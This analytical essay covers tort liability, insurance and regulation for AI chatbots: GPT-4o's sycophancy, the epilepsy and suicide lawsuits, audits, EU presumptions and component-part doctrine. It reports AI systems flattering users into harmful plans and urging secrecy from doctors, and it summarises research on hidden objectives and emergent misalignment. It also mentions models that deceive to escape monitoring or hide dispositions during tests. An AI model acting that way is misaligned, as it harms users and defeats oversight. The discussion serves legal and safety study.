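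Shavell assumes the same chance of suit for every firm, but his reasoning also applies to separate failures of one model. In the earlier example, the traceable failure caused $100 million of harm and the hidden one $400 million. Suppose a regulator requires the $20 million fix that halves the harm from the hidden failure. If the developer does not try to make harm harder to trace, liability alone leads it to halve only the harm from the traceable failure, which leaves $450 million of harm. The requirement alone leaves $300 million, and liability and the requirement together leave $250 million.

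A law that protected developers from lawsuits once they met the standard would eliminate the last $50 million of that improvement. Shavell notes that, as a general legal principle, complying with a regulation does not make a firm immune from liability.

The standard would not stop the developer from making the traceable failure harder to trace instead of fixing it. To ensure that the developer fixes it, the regulator would have to require that too.

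A regulator would also have to know that the hidden failure existed. In Shavell's model, the regulator knows the average harm, and in an extension it also knows something about the risk that the firms do not. He finds this advantage plausible for some environmental and health risks, which require special expertise. In AI, the developers have most of the expertise. Regulation also costs money even if no one is hurt, while courts act only after an injury. The case for regulating AI therefore depends mainly on how much harm never leads to a lawsuit, since the regulator will probably know less than the firms.

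### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurers might make up for some of what a regulator does not know. An insurer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes has a reason to investigate those customers and charge the careless ones more. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that people hoped insurers would do the same for cybersecurity, and that they mostly did not.

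In 2002 California passed a law that required companies to report breaches of personal information. Class actions followed, and insurers began to sell coverage for the cost. By 2012 the Department of Homeland Security was asking experts how to expand the market. Insurers were expected to learn from claims which precautions worked and to encourage them with discounts, much as fire insurance encourages people to install sprinklers. Insurers could also revise their terms every year, while a regulation might take many years to pass.

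Insurers could count breaches of personal data because the law required companies to disclose them. Most companies did not disclose other attacks, such as ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, so insurers knew much less about them. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to measure how secure a customer was. They relied on long questionnaires, which could show whether a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Most insurers ended up setting premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security was unlikely to pay less.

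Fear of lawsuits also made it harder to learn from attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that insurers supplied lawyers to oversee investigations, and that these lawyers sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case plaintiffs obtained the record. This is evidence that liability can lead firms to suppress information about a failure, though the firms already knew about these attacks.

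Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do reasonably well with crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and may become common enough to support good statistics, but are pessimistic about chatbots and AI agents. If a criminal uses AI to write malicious software, for example, the victim and the insurer may never find out that AI was involved. AI also changes quickly, and because many businesses depend on the same few models, one fault could hit a large share of an insurer's customers at once.

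The comparison with cybersecurity is imperfect because hackers change their methods to defeat new defences, whereas GPT-4o became flattering by accident. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that accidental failures might in theory be easier to predict from past data, but they think AI is developing too fast for this to help much. They want governments to require reports, audits and tests now, and point out that Congress did not require critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks until 2022.

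### The reply from advocates of AI insurance

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful. He works for a start-up in the AI insurance market, though he finished the research before he joined. He thinks the lack of past claims matters less than it seems, because an insurer can test a live AI model fairly cheaply by trying to make it misbehave. Nuclear insurers couldn't do that with a reactor, yet in the 1970s they estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report of the time estimated one in every 20,000 years.

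Trout also thinks cyber insurers have improved, since they now scan customers' systems continuously and generally require precautions such as a second proof of identity at login. Even crude premiums help, because they rise with the scale of a company's business and so discourage it from expanding a risky activity too far. He would like AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to cover catastrophes.

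Relying on insurers to reduce harm is reasonable for catastrophes but much weaker for mild, widespread harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds much less potential for insurers to reduce harm when the risks are small or when a product injures its own users. Excessive flattery by a chatbot usually fits both descriptions. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance probably will not work without liability, so insurers probably will not reduce harm for which no one is held liable.

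Many insurers are avoiding the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Trout agrees with the sceptics that the market needs government help, including laws that make developers disclose their safeguards.

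### Why Ramakrishnan changed his mind

In a September 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", Ramakrishnan argued that detailed government rules might be premature, because people did not yet understand AI safety well and highly dangerous capabilities had not emerged. In 2026 he still prefers negligence to other forms of tort liability, but he now says that such capabilities are emerging while AI safety is still poorly understood, and that regulation is urgently needed.

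His main reason is that liability discourages developers from investigating harm. He considers this unusually serious in AI because society depends on a few companies to discover the risks. He adds that a developer facing a ruinous judgement may rush ahead with an even riskier model, since it has little left to lose and might earn enough to survive.

Ramakrishnan suggests four changes that legislatures could consider:

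- A developer that loses a tort suit would pay extra damages if it had not found and disclosed the incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so.
- It would also pay extra if it had not employed credible independent experts to investigate that kind of risk periodically.
- If a developer wrongfully caused a catastrophe without having employed such experts, its directors and officers would be personally liable.
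- The developer, its directors and its officers would face further liability if the catastrophe might not have happened had the developer used a precaution that a comparable company was using.

The first two penalties depend on a successful suit, so they give developers the least reason to look for hidden failures. Suppose, in the two-failure example, that the extra damages equal the ordinary ones. A developer that had not employed experts would then expect to pay an extra $80 million for the traceable failure but only $4 million for the hidden one. It would have a strong incentive to pay experts to look for the traceable failure, but would pay for a search for the hidden one only if that cost less than $4 million.

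Ramakrishnan himself doubts that such penalties would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, and to give independent firms or officials the power to check that they do. The outside organisations that now test models need the developers' permission to use them, so they have a strong reason not to annoy the developers. Many of their staff used to work for those developers and may still own shares in them.

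### Laws that do not wait for an injury

Three states have passed laws that apply before anyone is hurt. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their procedures for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the law caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to file disclosures, publish and follow a risk framework, and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

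Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the only one of the three laws to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, places its heaviest duties on developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, these developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

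These rules would give auditors the access that outside testers now have to ask for, although the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. They also avoid the problem of proving causation. A developer breaks the Illinois law if it ignores its own published framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, even if no one has been hurt. It must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. However, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois and New York acts expressly bar private suits under them, so victims gain no new claim.

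The Illinois law would do little about sycophancy. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a largely unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. The disposition that caused 1,500 extra injuries in the earlier example would not qualify, because the injuries came from separate conversations.

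The required audit is also limited to the developer's compliance with its duties under the law and its internal controls. The audit rules don't require the auditor to test a model, so a developer could pass every year while selling a model with a dangerous disposition that nobody had thought to look for.

### What an audit can find

Better laws might not solve this problem, because regulators may be no better than courts at finding a hidden disposition. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even very sophisticated checks cannot reliably predict harms that emerge only once people use a system. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers.

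The GPT-4o case partly supports the objection, since the people writing AI rules had overlooked sycophancy. But OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and a patient auditor with access to the guidelines and the list of pre-launch tests could have compared them and noticed that no test covered it. This would not have required special foresight.

An auditor who can run the model can also measure a disposition directly, even if no user has been injured. At the rates in the earlier example, if the auditor held a thousand test conversations about reckless plans with each version, the old GPT-4o would endorse the plan in about 30 and the April version in about 90. A difference that large would almost never arise by chance.

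Such tests could also expose a superficial fix. If a developer had only filtered out advice to stop medication, an auditor could still find the model's flattery by asking it about family quarrels and hopeless businesses. A court hearing a claim about epilepsy tablets would have little reason to examine how the model responds on those other subjects.

Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 100,000, a thousand random tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. An auditor would need about 300,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance. Yet if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the behaviour would occur about 5,000 times a week. Testers can improve their odds by simulating likely triggers, such as a user who returns every night for a month, but only if they guess the triggers well. They could also miss a disposition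 that the model does not show when tested.

Even an accurate test measures the model's output, not its effect on users. Shavell's regulator needs an estimate of the harm to decide how much care to require, and a rate of 9 endorsements in 100 does not provide one. Producing that estimate would require following users after release and comparing their injuries with those of similar people who used another version.

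## Whether a design defect can be proved in an opaque trained model

Tests that compare the behaviour of two versions of a model would help plaintiffs as well as regulators. But a plaintiff with a products liability claim must also persuade a court that the behaviour amounts to a design defect, and that the defect injured him in particular.

### Two tests for a defective design

American states use two main tests for design defects. Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its omission left the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff usually has to identify the alternative. Under the older consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect.

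California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, uses both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-benefit test. Its standard jury instruction on risks and benefits, which Ramakrishnan quotes, favours plaintiffs more than the Restatement does. The plaintiff must prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and the developer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The feasibility and cost of a safer design are only factors for the jury to consider. So if nobody knows how well a safer design would have worked, the uncertainty tends to hurt the developer in California and the plaintiff in states that follow the Restatement.

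The consumer expectations test requires less technical evidence, but it covers fewer cases. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to products whose minimum safety people can judge from everyday experience. Most people probably expect that a chatbot will not encourage a teenager to kill himself, but they have no settled expectation about how warmly it should respond to a business plan.

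The test also works badly for people who never used the product. Ramakrishnan cites a case in which someone turned fertiliser into a weapon and the victims sued the manufacturer. The court dismissed the claim because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

### What could serve as the alternative design

It is unclear what a safer design would be for a model that nobody designed in detail. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) expects developers to argue that design-defect analysis does not suit language models, because no identifiable piece of programming produces a given reply. Ramakrishnan accepts that a model's standing instructions are part of its design, but says that developers discover the numbers inside the model through training rather than design them. He thinks that asking jurors about "an alternative design"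 will confuse them if the developer's real mistake was testing too little.

The developer's argument seems weaker than Ramakrishnan's because, as Abraham and Sharkey point out, a plaintiff does not have to explain how the model reached its reply. He needs to identify a safer version that the developer could have sold, and there are at least four candidates.

| Alternative design | How an expert could test it | Developer's likely reply |
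|---|---|---|
| An earlier version | Give both versions the same conversations | The earlier version was less capable |
| A filter on replies | Pass old replies through it and count what it blocks | It blocks harmless replies too |
| A refusal rule | Add the rule and repeat the conversations | Users lose advice they value |
| A different training objective | Repeat the relevant stage of training | This is expensive and may create other faults |

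An earlier version of the model is the easiest alternative design to defend as feasible, because the developer has already sold it. The case is especially strong for the April 2025 update, since OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. It is harder to make against GPT-4o as a whole. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused a 23-year-old's mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. If the plaintiffs proposed the model before the upgrade as the alternative, OpenAI could answer that going back would have deprived users of every other improvement.

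A suit filed in October 2026 relies on a refusal rule, and its facts resemble the example of the man with epilepsy. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule for reducing her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they allege that GPT-4o guided Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer, from her full dose to nothing in about 25 days and urged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February.

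Her parents point to OpenAI's published rules for its models, which do not let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text but give less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. The parents argue that OpenAI could have made medication advice equally off-limits.

This is good evidence that OpenAI knew how to write such a rule, but weaker evidence that the rule would have worked, because models sometimes break their rules, especially in long conversations. An expert would have to add the rule to GPT-4o and count how often the model followed it.

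The jury would also have to consider what other users would lose under the rule. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If each asked one question, a safeguard that wrongly blocked 1 per cent of the replies would withhold 3 million useful answers a week. A narrower rule against planning a reduction in prescribed medicine would withhold far fewer, so the parents would do better to argue for that one.

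OpenAI's spokesman said that Wan had used a model the company has since discontinued. Her claim concerns the model's safety when she used it, so discontinuing the model later does not answer it. A later fix can help a plaintiff in California, where courts have admitted such fixes as evidence in strict liability cases since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), although federal courts generally do not admit them to prove a defect.

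### From a difference in rates to one person's injury

Suppose the man with epilepsy hires an expert who repeats the auditor's test of 1,000 conversations with each version and gets the same counts, 30 endorsements from the old GPT-4o and 90 from the April version. Allowing for random variation, the true difference in endorsement rates is probably between 4 and 8 percentage points. If the expert had instead run 100 conversations with each version and counted 3 and 9 endorsements, the range would run from slightly below zero to about 12 points, and the expert could not rule out chance.

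The expert can then test the man's own conversation. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get different replies. Suppose the expert submits the man's messages 200 times to each version, and the April version praises his plan 180 times and the old version praises it 60 times. The old version would have had about a 70 per cent chance of not praising the plan, the figure assumed in the earlier example.

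Repeating the conversation gives much better evidence than an average over all users. It uses what the man wrote, so the parties have less room to argue about which group he belongs to. But it cannot show how he would have responded to a more cautious reply, so his overall chance stays at 49 per cent.

Long conversations are harder to repeat. If the expert submits months of messages up to the harmful reply, the old version has to continue a conversation that the new version shaped. If the expert starts from the first message, a person or a program has to play the user, and may not behave as the real user would have. The difficulty is greatest for mild flattery, which may matter only because it accumulates over hundreds of replies.

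An expert who compares many behaviours can also find differences that arise only by chance. If 100 behaviours did not change, testing each at the usual 5 per cent threshold will still produce about five apparent differences. Courts should therefore ask whether the expert chose the behaviour and the conversations before seeing any results.

The comparison also requires access to both versions. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan died, so a plaintiff's expert can no longer test it there. Stored copies of the models would be enough if OpenAI also kept the standing instructions, the filters and whatever the app remembered about the user. A court can order a developer to preserve all of this and let an expert run the tests. But if someone waits two years to see a lawyer, the developer may already have deleted it in the ordinary course of business.

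Testing a different training objective costs more, though it rarely requires building a model from scratch. The April update changed the reward signals in a late stage of training, so an expert could ask OpenAI to repeat that stage without the thumbs-up signal. Two runs with the same settings can produce somewhat different models, so one repetition might not be conclusive. Few plaintiffs could pay for several, and only OpenAI has the data. In California, however, a developer that refuses to run the experiment may struggle to prove that its design's benefits outweighed the risks.

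### What audits can show about the cause

Recent research has tried to find the source of a model's behaviour as well as measure it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training rewarded by mistake. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that did not call for it. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. The three teams with access to its numerical weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not.

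A plaintiff without a disclosure order is in roughly the same position as the fourth team. Automated auditors have also done worse than the successful human teams. In later Anthropic work on the same model, an AI agent found the objective in 13 per cent of its attempts under realistic conditions and in 42 per cent when the researchers pooled many investigations.

Other researchers have linked behaviour to particular training data by experiment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time. Neither the original GPT-4o nor a version trained on secure code did this. A jury could follow an experiment like this because it changes one thing and counts the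 results.

An expert cannot reliably find a defect by reading the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers that made no mention of owls, and trained another copy of the original model on those lists. The copy chose the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training.

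Plaintiffs often don't need this kind of evidence. It becomes useful when the developer blames the user's prompts or another firm's instructions, or when the proposed alternative is a different way of training. But the researchers deliberately created the faults they studied, and auditors may be less successful with faults that arose by accident.

### When the bad behaviour is evidence enough

Some plaintiffs may not need to prove an alternative design. Many states let a jury infer a defect from an obvious malfunction, such as the brakes of a new car failing on its first drive. This malfunction doctrine is the products liability version of *res ipsa loquitur*, a negligence rule that treats some accidents as themselves evidence of carelessness.

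Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the malfunction doctrine to negligence claims against AI developers. He suggests that a malfunction could be defined as the model behaving as a human would when committing a crime or intentional tort, or as the model violating a clear safety expectation of its user or third parties. Under either definition, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A judge could go further and make the developer prove that it took reasonable care.

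His reason is partly practical, because outside testers' ties to the developers may also make it hard for a plaintiff to find an expert witness. He also thinks the worst behaviour is strong evidence of carelessness. If a model encourages a suicidal user to kill himself, the developer probably either missed a serious risk it should have found or knew about the risk and released the model anyway.

The strength of that inference depends on how much more often a defective model behaves this way than a sound one. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all chatbots are defective, and that a defective one encourages suicide in 20 of every 10,000 conversations with suicidal users, while a sound one does so in 1. A chatbot seen encouraging suicide in one such conversation would then be about 95 per cent likely to be defective.

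A single reply is weak evidence of a slight bias that affects every answer. Suppose that 55 per cent of a defective chatbot's replies are noticeably too warm, compared with 50 per cent of a sound one's. Seeing one warm reply should raise a jury's estimate of the probability of a defect only from 50 to 52 per cent, even though an expert with 10,000 test conversations could easily prove the bias. The malfunction doctrine therefore helps most with the failures that are already easiest to trace.

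The doctrine has limits even when a chatbot encourages suicide. If only 5 per cent of chatbots were defective, the same conversation would put the probability of a defect at about 51 per cent. A carefully made chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will also sometimes behave terribly, which is a good reason to let the developer answer the inference with evidence of its testing, as Ramakrishnan would. The plaintiff must still prove causation, because the doctrine replaces only evidence of a defect or carelessness.

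### The American cases so far

Lawyers disagree about what *Garcia v. Character Technologies* decided. Ramakrishnan reads the May 2025 order as holding that a chatbot is a product. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a Mondaq article by defence lawyers, says the court left that question open when it let the claims proceed. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) says only that the chatbot "may be considered" a product. The court issued the order before any evidence was presented, so it decided at most that the plaintiff's allegations were enough for the case to continue. The case settled before the design-defect claims were tested.

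In the California cases, OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review. If the courts agree, the strict products liability claims could fail, though the negligence claims would survive.

*Raine v. OpenAI* shows how the dispute over causation may develop. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Careful testing is a defence to negligence but does not by itself defeat a strict liability claim.

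In its answer, OpenAI disputes causation by pointing to Raine's existing mental illness and says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His earlier illness makes causation harder for his parents to prove because it offers a competing explanation. The referrals suggest that some safeguards worked, but also that the chatbot repeatedly detected signs of danger and kept the conversation going. Comparing the chatbot with a version that ended such conversations or alerted a person would address causation more directly than counting referrals.

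*Raine* is now part of a coordinated proceeding. Lawyers requested coordination in November 2025, and after a hearing on 30 January, the court coordinated twelve cases in San Francisco in February as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases came from several counties, including Los Angeles and San Diego, and raise common questions of law and fact. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), left the trial judge to decide whether to include one further case.

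The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the eight cases described in the original motion. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In four of the eight, the plaintiffs use a California law against aiding suicide to argue that OpenAI was negligent.

Coordination should make a defect easier to prove, because the plaintiffs can share the cost of experts and one set of tests on GPT-4o could serve them all. It will help less with specific causation. A federal judge made a similar point in April 2026 in a suit against OpenAI by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Legal Newsline reports that OpenAI wanted the suit dismissed or paused because his mother's estate had already sued in state court. The judge refused, reasoning that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused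 her death was not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged them in a way that caused his suicide.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the San Francisco proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026) reports that one of the October suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old. By the end of October, the coordinated cases appear to have produced no trial verdict and no ruling on whether GPT-4o was defective.

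Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged. A state that sues over misleading claims does not usually have to prove that a design defect injured a particular person. The states may therefore be able to hold OpenAI liable over some behaviour when private plaintiffs cannot, if the company made a false statement about that behaviour.

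### The social media verdict

The closest these theories have come to a jury test is a case about Instagram and YouTube. Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* gave late January as the expected start of the first state trial over social media's effects on young people. The jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor and awarded millions of dollars. On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, though Meta expects to win on appeal. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of any content on the platform.

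The verdict shows that a jury can attribute psychological harm to a digital design despite other possible causes. According to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*, the parties to the next round of cases have argued over whether jurors should hear about another possible cause, alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes.

The jury's verdict is less informative about proving a design defect. Ramakrishnan notes that in 2023 the California court handling these cases ruled that social media platforms were not products but allowed the negligence claims to proceed. The jury therefore seems to have applied neither of the two design-defect tests.

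Separating design from content is also easier for Instagram than for ChatGPT. Meta could remove endless scrolling without changing anyone's posts, but OpenAI cannot remove flattery without changing what the model writes. However, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, is less likely to protect a chatbot that writes its own replies. The Mondaq commentary predicts that AI companies will rely more on the First Amendment.

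Claims over psychological harm may fail in some states regardless of the design. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because it concluded that the state's product liability law requires a physical injury.

### Europe's new presumptions

The European Union has changed the rules of proof through its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it will not help anyone injured by GPT-4o in 2025. A later update that substantially modifies an older model may count as a new product.

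The directive imposes strict liability for defective products. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard resembles the American consumer expectations test, but protects bystanders better because it does not depend on what the product's users expect.

Claimants must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. But once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters for a trained model because the defendant might otherwise disclose only a file of several hundred billion parameters.

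The court must presume a defect in three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.
- The harm resulted from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The presumption for broken safety rules may seldom help with sycophancy because, as Ball pointed out, the EU's AI Act never mentions it. Like Ramakrishnan's proposal, the presumption for obvious malfunctions fits encouragement of suicide much better than slightly excessive warmth. The penalty for withholding evidence is probably the most useful for a hidden disposition, because a developer that refuses to let an expert compare two versions of its model risks losing on the issue of defect.

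Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must also presume causation if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. In complex cases, if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume whichever one he cannot prove. The directive's preamble says that a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics to show this difficulty. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

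If the man with epilepsy proved that the April version was defective, a court might well accept that its flattery typically leads to injuries like his and presume that the defect caused his injury. OpenAI would then have to show that he would have stopped taking his tablets anyway, and his 49 per cent on that question would no longer defeat his claim.

The directive's presumptions apply less clearly to the 1,400 injured users. A 29 per cent chance that the model caused an injury does not make causation "likely" in the ordinary sense, so the presumption for complex cases should not help them. The presumption for typical injuries might help all 1,400, but the developer could answer that 71 per cent of the injuries would have happened without the defect. The directive does not specify whether such figures would rebut the presumption, and national courts may reach different answers.

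They may also disagree about whether bad advice counts as a defect at all. The new directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not defective for printing dangerous health advice, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The comparison is not exact, because a chatbot is software as well as a source of information. But a developer could rely on it much as American defendants rely on the distinction between design and content.

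The directive provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and some loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as savings put into a hopeless business. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped with some fault-based claims by letting courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. That link can be very hard to prove when a developer skips a test. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The man who lost his savings would have to rely on national law, which may not compensate such losses and will usually require him to show a link between the developer's carelessness and the model's output.

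## Whether a foundation model developer answers for products built by others

OpenAI trained GPT-4o and ran the chatbot that people used, so plaintiffs had one obvious company to sue. Many AI products involve several companies. Suppose a developer trains a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other firms build products. A second firm trains it further (fine-tunes it) on conversations with life coaches so that it sounds encouraging. A third firm uses the fine-tuned model in an app for people with epilepsy. The app praises a user's plan to stop taking his epilepsy medication, and he stops, has a seizure and breaks his hip.

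Each firm can blame the others. The developer sold a general-purpose model under terms that forbade medical use. The fine-tuner received a model that was already too agreeable, and nobody told it that patients would use the product. The app maker wrote only an interface and a page of instructions, and could not inspect the model. Kim (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* that liability for AI harm is hard to allocate mainly because many people's conduct contributes to the harm, and that the supposed autonomy of AI distracts from this problem.

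The app maker is usually the easiest of the three to sue. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the Supreme Court of California confirmed that strict liability for a product covers defects traceable to another company's component. If a court treats the app as a product, its maker therefore cannot avoid liability by proving that the flattery came from the model. But the app maker may be a start-up with almost no money. The families of sailors exposed to asbestos faced a similar problem in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), a U.S. Supreme Court case. The asbestos makers had gone bankrupt and the Navy was apparently immune, so the families sued the makers of the ships' pumps and turbines. A user hurt by a small app will likewise look for a defendant that can pay, which will often be the model's developer.

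### The component-part doctrine

American courts already have a rule for suppliers of parts. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the Supreme Court of California quoted in *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc* (2016), makes a supplier liable in two situations:

- The component is itself defective, and its defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

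Otherwise, the supplier of a sound part is not liable for harm caused by the finished product. The Restatement's commentary explains that such liability would force suppliers to scrutinise products they had no role in developing, and to learn enough to review the decisions of the firm already responsible for them.

That reasoning suits a developer that cannot study every app its thousands of business customers build, but it does not excuse a fault in the model itself. A model that was already too agreeable when the developer released it will tend to be too agreeable in both a tutoring app and a banking app, and the developer can discover this by testing its own model. Such an inherited disposition is therefore the strongest case for holding the developer liable as the supplier of a defective part, like the maker of a valve that sticks in any ship.

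The developer's best reply is that a general-purpose model has no single use by which to judge its safety. The same warmth may be harmless in an app that writes birthday cards and dangerous in one for patients. This argument is fair for mild flattery but less so for a model that helps users plan to stop taking prescribed medicine, because that behavior is hard to defend in any app.

The second route depends on what the developer did for the app maker. The developer may have taken a substantial part in the integration if its engineers helped choose the fine-tuning data or write the app's instructions, but probably not if it only sold access. The rule therefore gives developers some reason to avoid working closely with customers who could use help with safety.

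### Sand, valves and asbestos

Suppliers of raw materials are the best protected from liability. Under the Restatement's commentary, a basic material such as sand cannot be defectively designed, so the manufacturer is liable for using it badly. A foundation model differs from sand, which varies little between suppliers, because its developer chooses the training data and reward signals that shape its behaviour. This difference weakens a developer's case for the same protection.

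The component-part doctrine does not always protect suppliers of raw materials such as sand. It applies when a manufacturer turns a sound material into a different product and a defect in that product hurts someone. Flavio Ramos worked for decades in a metal foundry with molten metal and with moulds made from plaster, sand, limestone and marble, and he blamed the fumes and dust for his lung disease. The Supreme Court of California held that the doctrine did not apply to his claims against the suppliers, because he alleged that the materials themselves hurt him while he used them as the suppliers intended. The court did not decide whether the materials were defective, so Ramos still had to prove a defect or a failure to warn.

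An app that adds only a logo and a page of instructions to a developer's model barely transforms it. The user reads sentences the model wrote, in roughly the way the developer intended, so his case resembles that of Ramos, although Ramos was not using a finished product. The court also discussed *Webb v. Special Electric*, in which a company supplied raw asbestos for other firms' products. Because the asbestos itself allegedly injured the end user, the supplier's duty to warn was a separate question from the component-part doctrine. A model's disposition can similarly pass into an app unchanged. Extensive fine-tuning looks more like a real transformation.

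*O'Neil* is more favorable to developers. O'Neil served on an aircraft carrier from 1965 to 1967 and died of an asbestos-related cancer about four decades later. His family sued two companies that had supplied the ship's valves and pumps more than 20 years before he came aboard. Some of those parts had originally contained asbestos, but the Navy had long since replaced it with asbestos from other manufacturers. The Supreme Court of California held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use. It was not enough that the companies could have foreseen the replacements.

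App makers replace models too. If the epilepsy app had switched to a competitor's model the month before the injury, the original developer could rely on *O'Neil*, even if the app still used instructions written for the old model. Some apps also send different messages to different models, so the user would have to show which model wrote the harmful reply. The *O'Neil* court suggested in a footnote that the case for liability would be stronger if a product needed a defective part to work. It left that question open, and a foundation model does not need any particular fine-tuning or app to work.

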